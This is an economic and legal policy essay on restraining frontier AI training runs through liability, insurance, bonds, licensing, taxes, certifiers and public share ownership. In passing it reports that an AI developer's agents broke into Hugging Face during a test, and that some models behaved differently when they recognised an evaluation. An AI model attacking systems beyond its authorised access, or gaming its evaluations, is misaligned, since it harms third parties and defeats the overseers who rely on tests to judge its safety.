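Negligence does better here. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk to 1 in 2,000. Someone who bore the whole loss would save an expected $5 billion by taking it. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the developer's expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million. Under negligence, it saves the developer the full $1 billion if courts treat it as part of reasonable care, because a developer that takes it is then not liable.

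| Who decides | Most they would spend on the precaution |
|---|---|
| Someone who bears the whole loss | $5 billion |
| A $1 trillion developer under negligence | $1 billion |
| A $1 trillion developer under strict liability | $0.5 billion |

The advantage disappears if the court doesn't know the precaution exists. And a developer that meets the standard then pays nothing towards the remaining $5 billion of expected harm.

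A developer could plausibly be worth $1 trillion. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* puts Anthropic's value at about $1.4 trillion at the top of the price range for its share sale. But market value is the price investors put on future profits, and it can't all be turned into cash for victims. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and the company also has computing commitments to pay. If Anthropic caused a catastrophe, its shares would probably collapse just as victims sought compensation, and its landlords and lenders would want money too. The $1 billion used in the calculation is therefore generous to liability.

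Liability also gives developers no reason to make a very bad disaster less bad. A developer that would go bankrupt over a $2 trillion loss has no further financial reason to keep it from growing to $10 trillion. If the disaster would ruin the company even without a lawsuit, the threat of damages adds nothing, because the company would lose everything anyway. Damages change behaviour most when the harm is serious but the company survives it.

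### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens and leaves them unable to cover the damage. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the resulting harm. He also argues that when a system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but that could easily have been catastrophic, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

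In the example, the developer already expects to pay $1 billion of the $10 billion, so damages for near misses have to cover the other $9 billion. If one in ten such runs leads to a smaller accident with the same underlying cause, the developer should pay $90 billion for each accident on top of ordinary compensation, because 0.1 × $90 billion is $9 billion. A $1 trillion company could pay that, though with difficulty. If only one run in 1,000 led to such an accident, the award would have to be $9 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. For this developer, the scheme can cover the full expected harm only if near misses are at least nine times as common as the disaster.

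A court would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Two experts could differ a hundredfold about how likely the Hugging Face attack was to become one, and the award would differ by as much. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the training run would need much the same estimate, so this difficulty counts against liability only if regulators can estimate the risk better than courts.

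The US Constitution is a more specific obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $90 billion for an attack that did minimal economic damage would be many thousands of times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil's case, although a $90 billion award would stretch that reasoning severely. Most states also allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that the law would have to change.

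I worry that these incentives would encourage secrecy, because a company facing $90 billion for an accident that nobody has traced to it has a strong reason to say nothing. OpenAI did identify itself as the source of the July attack. Heavier penalties for concealment and rewards for whistleblowers would help, but only if someone inside the company is willing to talk. A developer might also spend its safety budget on preventing small, visible accidents while doing nothing to prevent a disaster. Weil proposes reserving the biggest awards for accidents that the developer could have prevented by measures that would also have reduced the risk of disaster.

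### Insurance and bonds

Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay for the risk before any harm occurs. A fair premium for $10 trillion of cover on the example run would be $10 billion, which the developer would have to pay even if the run caused no harm. The insurer would have a strong incentive to inspect the run and charge less for a safer one.

Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can see how careful their customers are, but can weaken it when they can't, because someone else then pays for the customer's carelessness. He also examined a simpler rule that bars anyone without a minimum amount of assets from an activity. This rule excludes people who would take risks they couldn't pay for, but also some whose activity is worthwhile.

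Insurers seem reluctant to cover AI risks. Anthropic warned of uninsurable damages, citing insurers' expertise as well as their capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company's insurance didn't even cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Even if an insurer promised to pay $10 trillion, it wouldn't have the money, so it would be judgment-proof too.

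Supporters can reply that the law could require a smaller amount, say $100 billion, which would still pay for inspections and for a large share of the plausible accidents. If no insurer would cover a training run at any price, supporters would conclude that the run shouldn't happen. Critics disagree, because insurers also refuse cover when they lack data, and in that case compulsory insurance amounts to a ban that no legislature voted for.

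A bond does not require an insurer. The developer deposits money before the run, loses it if the model does serious harm, and otherwise gets it back after some years. The money is available even if the developer goes bankrupt and its shares become worthless. But a $100 billion bond would cost the developer $5 billion a year if it could have earned five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere. Only the richest developers could afford that. Driving out some competitors might reduce the racing that Armstrong and colleagues describe, but it would also give the remaining developers more power. There is also no obvious date for returning the money, since someone may misuse a stolen model long after training. A deposit that shrank as the model passed inspections would be cheaper.

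### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of what a reactor accident might cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now provides two layers of compensation for victims. The operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each of its large reactors, in annual instalments of about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers total a little over $16 billion.

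The operators owe nothing above that amount. The act commits Congress to decide what else to do for the victims, which could mean imposing a new charge on the industry or spending taxpayers' money. Congress extended the scheme in 2024 for another 40 years.

Three Mile Island, the worst American reactor accident, cost the insurers about $71 million, far below the limit. Fukushima is a better test of the cap, because in 2016 the Japanese government estimated its total cost, including decommissioning, at ¥21.5 trillion (about $190 billion at the time), more than ten times what the American scheme could pay. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since operators pay no premium for the part of the risk above it. Its defenders answer that victims of a major accident can collect without proving that anyone was careless. They also argue that there might have been no private nuclear industry without the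 cap, though this persuades only people who wanted the industry.

The scheme's best idea for AI may be the shared layer. Each operator pays for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Developers in a race have no way to charge a careless rival for the risk it creates. A common fund would make them pay for some of the harm that rival causes, and they know enough to object to its carelessness. But five developers would each have to promise $20 billion to create a $100 billion layer, which would cover only 1% of a $10 trillion loss. An AI disaster might also sharply reduce the value of all five at once, just when they had to pay into the fund.

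### Testing first, then liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles look for a way to make liability work for companies that can't pay. In their model, nobody knows beforehand how an algorithm will affect people outside the company, but a test can reveal this. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough to produce the best result for society. When testing is cheap, however, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close, even if developers can lose only a limited amount.

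The same invented run shows why. Suppose a test catches 19 out of 20 dangerous models and the developer doesn't release them. The chance of disaster falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the expected loss from $10 billion to $500 million. The developer can expect to pay only $50 million of that, so the shortfall falls from $9 billion to $450 million. Testing removes most of the cases in which the company couldn't have paid in full. Liability gives the company a reason to build a safer model in the first place, which a test of the finished model doesn't do.

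How far this applies to frontier AI depends on the tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic has also disclosed that some models behaved differently when they seemed to recognise an evaluation, NDTV Profit reports. If the most dangerous models are also the best at passing the test, it will catch far fewer than 19 out of 20 of them, and most of the shortfall will return.

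### American law in late 2026

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Most injury claims therefore rest on state law, much of it written for people, products and ordinary software. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the law doesn't make them strictly liable.

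LASST relied on this law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face intrusion. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute through its agents. It also alleges that making others bear the harms of OpenAI's unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This second claim is close to Pigou's argument. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

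LASST was not the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, so it has to show an injury of its own. It points to the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other work to brief regulators and the public. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST is seeking a court order against unauthorised access, not damages. Even a complete victory would therefore not establish how much a developer owes for an intrusion by its AI agent.

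Other plaintiffs want courts to stop the training itself. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims by the next day, when Bot Mutiny published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Florida had already asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking penalties as well as limits on self-improving models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

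State attorneys general can sue on behalf of many people with small losses, which eases one of the problems Shavell identified. Damages leave the developer to decide whether a run is worth its price, whereas an injunction gives a judge the right to stop the run. However, judges have no staff of engineers and hear only the cases that someone brings.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. A House Democrat circulated a draft in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using the developers' products, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Ball's plan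 would offer protection to developers that accept private certification.

Several broader drafts would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate version that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, the usual starting point for a negligence claim. Anthropic's draft bill would displace certain state laws too. Overriding a state's AI statutes doesn't necessarily abolish ordinary injury claims, so the effect on liability depends heavily on the wording. A federal law could let victims sue for negligence but still remove California's rule that stops defendants from blaming the AI.

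## Can licences, taxes or permits do the job while companies keep the runs?

A regulator can act before a training run starts, whereas a court can make a developer pay only after someone has suffered harm, and by then the developer may not have the money. Under regulation, the company still owns the weights and takes most of the profit, but it gives up part of its right to decide how much to train and when.

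### Four ways to restrain a run

Under a licensing system, a developer planning a training run above a legal threshold, say 10²⁶ calculations, must first show an agency how it will test the model and guard the weights. The agency can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as pausing the run at agreed points for tests. To catch anyone who starts such a run without a licence, the agency would need regular reports from cloud providers and data-centre owners about who is using their chips.

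A tax leaves the decision with the developer but makes training more expensive. In the invented run with small outside benefits, the owner prefers scale 10, while scale 6 is best for everyone. At scale 6, further training does outsiders a net harm of $8 billion per unit. A tax of $8 billion a unit therefore makes the owner stop there, paying $48 billion in tax and keeping $36 billion. In the version where outsiders benefit greatly, the right policy is a subsidy of $5 billion a unit.

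Governments could tax computation, which cloud providers already measure for billing. They could instead tax the risk a run creates, which would reward careful developers, but someone would have to estimate the risk first.

With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of training computation and lets developers buy and sell shares of it. This works well for pollution when a tonne from one chimney does about as much harm as a tonne from another, but training runs are different. Suppose a second developer earns only 12x − x² from a run of scale x, and each developer starts with permits for 6 units. The first will buy 2 units from the second, and their joint profit will rise by $8 billion. But if each run does x² of harm, runs of 8 and 4 do $8 billion more harm than two runs of 6, which cancels the gain. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds more generally that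 fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. A rich developer could also buy permits just to keep them from its rivals.

Regulators usually control electricity and water companies through rate-of-return regulation, which lets a company charge enough to cover its running costs plus a fair percentage on the capital it has invested. This stops a monopoly from overcharging, which is a different problem from harm to outsiders. It might still make a race safer, because limiting profits would shrink the prize, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take more precautions when they lose less by coming second. However, Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility invests too much if its permitted return exceeds its cost of capital. If an AI company can raise money at 8% and the regulator allows 10%, every extra $10 billion of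 data centres adds $200 million a year to its profit, which gives it a reason to build more of the machines that the regulator was worried about.

### A fixed price or a fixed amount

With perfect information, an $8 billion tax and a cap of 6 have the same effect on the run. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which works better when the regulator has to guess the company's costs. He treats the regulated quantity as something good, such as clean air, so for a training run let q be the computation a developer gives up. B(q) is the benefit of that restraint to everyone else, and C(q) is the profit the developer loses. The advantage of a price over a quantity is

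Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of giving up one more unit. C″, which is positive, measures how fast that cost rises as the developer gives up more. B″ measures how the benefit of giving up one more unit changes. It is negative because the biggest runs are the most dangerous, so the first units given up prevent the most harm. The tax is better when Δ is positive, and the cap is better when it is negative. Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″, so the tax is better if the cost of giving up one more unit changes faster than the benefit. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same rule can guide several governments that regulate separately and affect one another, provided their uncertainties are independent.

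Suppose the developer's profit from a run of scale x is either 16x − x² or 24x − x² billion dollars, with equal odds, and only the developer knows which. A tax of $8 billion per unit of scale then leads to a run of scale 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. A cap of 6 leads to a run of scale 6 in both. The table compares the tax and the cap for three rates at which the net harm from each further unit might rise. In all three, that harm is $8 billion at scale 6.

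| Rise in harm from one unit to the next | Best scale | Scale under the tax | Scale under the cap | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 4.4 or 7.6 | 4 or 8 | 6 | Tax, by $3 billion |
| $2 billion | 5 or 7 | 4 or 8 | 6 | No difference |
| $8 billion | 5.6 or 6.4 | 4 or 8 | 6 | Cap, by $12 billion |

When damage rises steeply, the best scale for a run hardly depends on how profitable it is. But a tax still lets a developer with a very profitable run scale up to 8, where the harm is severe. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price for each flight might bring too few planes, and people would die, so it is better to order the number needed.

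Some people expect AI to become uncontrollable above some level of ability. That supports a cap rather than a tax only if the regulator knows roughly where the level is, because damage would then rise steeply at a known point. But the regulator may have no idea where it is. Expected harm then rises gradually across the whole range where the level might lie, which favours a tax.

The formula also assumes that surprises about profit are unrelated to surprises about harm. That is doubtful for AI, since a model that turns out more capable than expected will probably be both more profitable and more dangerous. If the harm per unit rose and fell by $4 billion with the profit per unit, the cap would be better by $8 billion even in the middle row of the table.

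The cap also has a practical advantage. Weitzman notes that taxes are at a disadvantage when an inspector can easily check whether a company has met a standard but can't measure its output on a continuous scale. Although computation is fairly easy to measure, danger isn't, and a regulator may be able to tell whether a developer has isolated its test machines long before it can estimate the risk in dollars.

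### How fast to adopt something that may be disastrous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how policy should change as evidence accumulates. In its model, each sector of the economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that produces more and improves faster. There is a probability µ that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, and from then on the new technology does damage in proportion to its power. A sector that has switched has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers µ.

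A sector should switch to a new technology when the gain this year exceeds µ × λ × η × L, where L is the loss from being stuck with that technology after a disaster. L includes the output the old technology would have produced, plus all later damage beyond the value of what the new one produces.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the new technology produces 1.2 a year and the old one 1, and that after a disaster the new technology would do damage worth twice its output. People discount the future by 5% a year, the old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 3%. L is then 85. If λ is 10% and η is one half, the sector should switch once µ falls below 4.7%. If the new technology instead improves by 4% a year, L rises to 145 and the sector should wait until µ is below 2.8%.

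A more promising technology can warrant slower adoption, because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities. When growth is fast, most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. There are exceptions, because faster growth can also speed up adoption in the early years by making the old technology look worse. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits the claim to cases where the possible damage is large.

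In this model, private companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would fix that. If such taxes aren't feasible, the government can ban the technology where it could do the most harm until the risk looks low enough.

These are restrictions on use, and it isn't clear how far the argument extends to training. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. That is plausible for a finished model, which testers can study while hospitals and banks wait to adopt it. Society may learn much less while a training run is delayed, because the model it needs to study doesn't exist yet. Safety research on older models can still continue.

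Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are more pessimistic about taxes. Developers disagree about how dangerous their algorithms are, and the regulator can't see what they believe, so no Pigouvian tax produces the best result. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox (a closed environment for experiments), then approve or withdraw the algorithm based on the results. This too would regulate release, after the training run has already taken place.

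The threat of regulation can delay useful technology even when no law passes. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. A years-long threat to regulate AI could deter some useful work in the same way without making anyone safer.

### Computation is a poor measure of danger

A licence, tax or permit has to be based on something measurable, usually computation, because frontier training takes huge numbers of scarce chips and bigger runs have fairly predictably produced better models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two such thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Caputo thought the link between bigger runs and better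 models was breaking, because developers were getting large improvements from "reasoning" methods that use more computation after pretraining or when the model answers a question. Companies still plan pretraining runs, including the one Anthropic has delayed, but a threshold based on pretraining alone would misjudge a model that owed most of its ability to later stages.

Thresholds also go out of date. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by about 400% a year, so the same work takes a fifth of the computation after a year. At that pace, a developer could match a 10²⁵ run two years later with 4 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, small companies' ordinary runs grow until they cross it, so the rule then covers firms that are nowhere near the frontier and may be unable to afford compliance.

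Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model. The rules would cover everything a frontier developer trains, including models it only uses internally, and how it runs its research. This suits an industry in which final runs use a small share of research computing, and it suits models whose weights change almost every week. A newcomer could still escape the rules until the government recognised it as a frontier developer, so the agency would still need some measure of size, at least to know where to look.

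Another problem with a tax on computation is that it falls equally on a dangerous experiment and a safety test that uses the same number of chips. It also encourages developers to find more efficient algorithms, which make the next dangerous model cheaper for everyone to train.

### Competing inspectors

The people best able to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough mostly work for developers. A government agency would have to hire them at government salaries or rely on what the companies tell it. Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up, so his plan has several government-authorised private certifiers compete for developers' business. The certifiers could differ in price, technical standards and how they check compliance. To be protected from lawsuits, a developer would have to meet one certifier's heightened standard of care.

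Competition among certifiers has advantages because nobody yet knows which tests work, and a certifier with a bad method wouldn't impose it on the whole industry. An intermediary could also pass safety information between rivals that might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. But developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. A certifier with perhaps five possible customers would be even more reluctant to offend one.

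Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. Government oversight is central to all of them, because the government can refuse to authorise a lax body. Officials would have to recognise lax inspection, so the state would need to know less under this plan but would still need expertise. Protection from suits over customers' misuse would rightly not cover OpenAI for a break-in by its own agents, but after the worst accidents, certification would not help victims collect damages that the developer can't pay.

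A public licensing agency can also fall under the industry's influence, which economists call capture. The companies have enormous sums at stake in each decision, while each member of the public has little at stake, and officials may hope to work for the companies later. Developers may even welcome licences that smaller rivals can't afford. Weitzman mentions that if an executive agency set prices while the legislature set quantities, prices would be more flexible but perhaps more exposed to special interests. For AI, this is a reason to put the main limits in a statute and leave the agency to inspect, though a badly chosen limit would then be slow to correct.

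### What binds developers in December 2026

No government in the United States or the EU requires a developer to get a licence before starting a training run. The binding laws mainly cover publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and putting models on the market.

The EU has the strongest powers. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to change it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, so officials may hear of a run before it finishes. But they can't forbid the run, and the Act exempts research, testing and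 development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's research prototype would probably have been exempt when it attacked Hugging Face.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law doesn't let the state stop a training run, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI expected to spend on computing every ten minutes in 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, and that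 new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. An audit can examine how a company supervises its training runs, but a state would need a separate power to halt one.

The White House accord of 29 September covers training runs more directly than these laws, but it isn't binding. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each also promised an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines of 31 December for the internal team and the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls,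 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January too.

Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. This encourages companies to look for lenient auditors, as Ball's plan does, but here no public body authorises the auditors. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust problems, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The federal task force formed after the accord had no announced role in enforcing it as of October, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Its head, Jay Clayton, has pointed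 to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. This approach gives officials access to knowledge they lack, but it also lets companies influence how their own risk is assessed.

Compliance with the president's June order on examining models before release is voluntary too. Proposals in Congress go further. AP lists continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading ideas, and some lawmakers want developers to keep a "kill switch" for stopping their systems. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach the president. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports to come closer to a veto-proof majority than rules strong enough to slow a training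 run.

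## Would public shareholders, a foundation or a trust restrain a company?

A law strict enough to slow a training run might not survive a presidential veto, but owners can act without one. Whoever holds enough votes in a developer can replace its directors, who can order the chief executive to delay a run. In 2026 Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and OpenAI all talked about giving the public shares in AI companies, mostly to spread the money around. Whether those shares would also make training safer depends on whether they carry votes and what whoever casts them cares about.

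### Profit without a vote

Suppose a run earns $20 billion and imposes $15 billion of expected harm on citizens, with no benefit to outsiders. The run is worth doing because it produces a net gain of $5 billion. Private owners who ignore the harm would correctly go ahead, but they would also go ahead if the harm were $150 billion.

If the government gets 5% of the shares and no vote, it collects $1 billion and the managers face the same choice as before. If it gets 50% and the deciding vote, and counts only its own profit and the harm to citizens, it refuses a run that is worth doing, because its $10 billion share of the profit is less than the $15 billion of harm. A government that owned the whole company would accept the run, because it would receive the full $20 billion.

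| Who decides | Profit they count | Harm they count | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners | $20 billion | None | Go ahead |
| Private owners, with a passive 5% public stake | $19 billion | None | Go ahead |
| A government with 50% and the deciding vote | $10 billion | $15 billion | Refuse |
| A government with 100% | $20 billion | $15 billion | Go ahead |

A controlling owner who gets a share a of the profit P, and who counts all of the harm H, approves a run when aP is greater than H. An owner with a half share therefore wrongly rejects only runs whose harm is between half the profit and all of it. That mistake matters little to someone who thinks the dangerous runs would do ten or a hundred times more harm than they earn.

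Taxing the profit doesn't solve the problem in this example. If the government also takes 21% of the profit, the federal corporate rate, it receives $12.1 billion in all, which is still less than $15 billion. A bargain could solve it. The private shareholders could give the government $6 billion of their $10 billion in exchange for its consent, which would leave both better off. This kind of bargaining, Coase's solution, works better among a few shareholders than among eight billion people, but a payment to the Treasury doesn't necessarily reach the people at risk.

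### From half the company to a twentieth

Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced in June, would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading developers to hand over half their stock. The government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The fund would pay dividends to all Americans at first and later finance healthcare, education and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026).

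Sanders argues that the companies built their models from everyone's books, songs, code and conversations, so everyone has a claim on the proceeds. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* explains that his proposal follows the example of the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. Those funds are a good guide to sharing money but not to controlling a company. Alaska's fund is best known for its yearly payments to residents, and Norway's may hold no more than 10% of the voting shares in almost any company.

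Equal board representation doesn't give the government control either, because a tied motion fails. The government's directors could block a run that needed the board's approval, but they couldn't stop one already under way if the private directors all voted against them. The bill would therefore restrain training far more if every large run needed the board's approval than if managers could start runs without it.

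Trump also likes the idea of public shares. On 5 June he told reporters that public ownership "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies the government might take a stake in, though Anthropic was not taking part in the plan for a public fund, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026).

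The Trump administration had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025. It accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the precedent is a passive stake. Two weeks before that deal, when the government owned no Intel shares, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. This suggests that the voting rights in such a deal are a poor guide to how much pressure a president can apply.

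OpenAI's suggestion looks more like the Intel stake than the Sanders plan. Altman asked to meet the senator and told him that he also wanted the public to have equity but couldn't support 50%. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by 2 July the company was considering giving the government 5%, a move that could improve relations with the administration and head off public anger. A 5% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion is worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American, but receiving that money would not give anyone a say over training.

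Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a public stake should be deliberately passive. A ring-fenced fund, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended. The fund would either have no board seats or fill them with independent directors who have a narrow financial role. The company would get no exemption from liability or competition law, no preference in government purchasing and no promise of rescue.

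Kalash wants legislatures to make the safety rules, and independent regulators and courts to enforce them. The fund would determine who gets the money but would not itself restrain the company. Under another of his terms, a state that supplies computing or other support could require the company to deposit its safety documents with a third party, so that they remain available if the company fails.

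When Kalash wrote in late July, the Intel stake already existed and OpenAI's 5% was still under discussion. Sanders's transfer had not become law by October, and the White House accord of September transfers no shares. Anthropic set up five classes of stock for its listing and reserved none for a government. OpenAI isn't planning to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so it could still set aside a public stake before then.

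### A regulator with shares to protect

Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $8 billion of profit and spare the public $15 billion of expected harm. The rule is clearly worth having, but a finance ministry gives less weight to a harm that may never happen than to a shortfall in this year's budget. If officials give the harm only a fifth of its real weight, they see a benefit of $3 billion. They adopt the rule if the government owns 5% of the developer, because its share of the lost profit is $0.4 billion, but not if it owns 50%, because its share is then $4 billion.

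Governments already have a financial interest in company profits through corporate tax, and they still regulate profitable companies. A passive 5% stake would add little to that interest, while owning half the company would add a lot.

Kalash worries that a government that owned part of a company would investigate it less aggressively and hesitate to impose liability on it. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government incentives to keep the companies from ever failing. A rescue could at least allow a bankrupt developer's victims to be paid. But taxpayers would then pay for the harm, and managers who expect a rescue have less reason to prevent that harm.

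It helps to have one body own the shares and another set the rules. In China, one organisation both regulates tobacco and makes nearly all the country's cigarettes. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor but leaves safety on its offshore platforms to a separate agency. The American version would be weaker than Norway's if the president could dismiss the heads of both the fund and the regulator.

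### Selling shares to the whole world

A national fund would leave most of the people at risk without a share. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting almost anyone buy shares in a company developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote the 2013 racing model, leaves open whether there should be one such company or several.

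The company would list on a stock exchange. Investors anywhere, including foreign governments, could buy its shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. His illustration has three classes of share, all with a claim on profit, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, and founders could get the 1,000-vote shares. The host government, most likely the United States, would keep its power to set safety standards, forbid a product or halt development. It would promise not to seize the company, tax it punitively or force out foreign shareholders.

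Bostrom expects politicians and rich people who own part of the leading company to defend it against seizure. Rivals such as China would have somewhat less reason to race against a company in which they held shares and votes. The arrangement also uses existing company law, so nobody has to negotiate a treaty first.

Bostrom argues that ownership by public shareholders would also be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans held equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, 4.2% of the world's people would own it all, for a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are very unequal, but share ownership is slightly less so, and taxes on the profits would spread the gains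 further.

That comparison is more about money than votes. If founders held 1% of all the company's shares, in the class with 1,000 votes per share, and everyone else held ordinary shares with one vote each, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

Even if every share carried one vote, shareholders wouldn't weigh the harm properly. Bostrom mentions that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's listed shares. Suppose they own the same fraction of this company and that harm falls equally on every citizen. They would receive $10.8 billion of the run's $20 billion profit and suffer 1% of the harm. If they voted only in their own interests, they would approve the run unless the harm exceeded $1.08 trillion, 54 times the profit.

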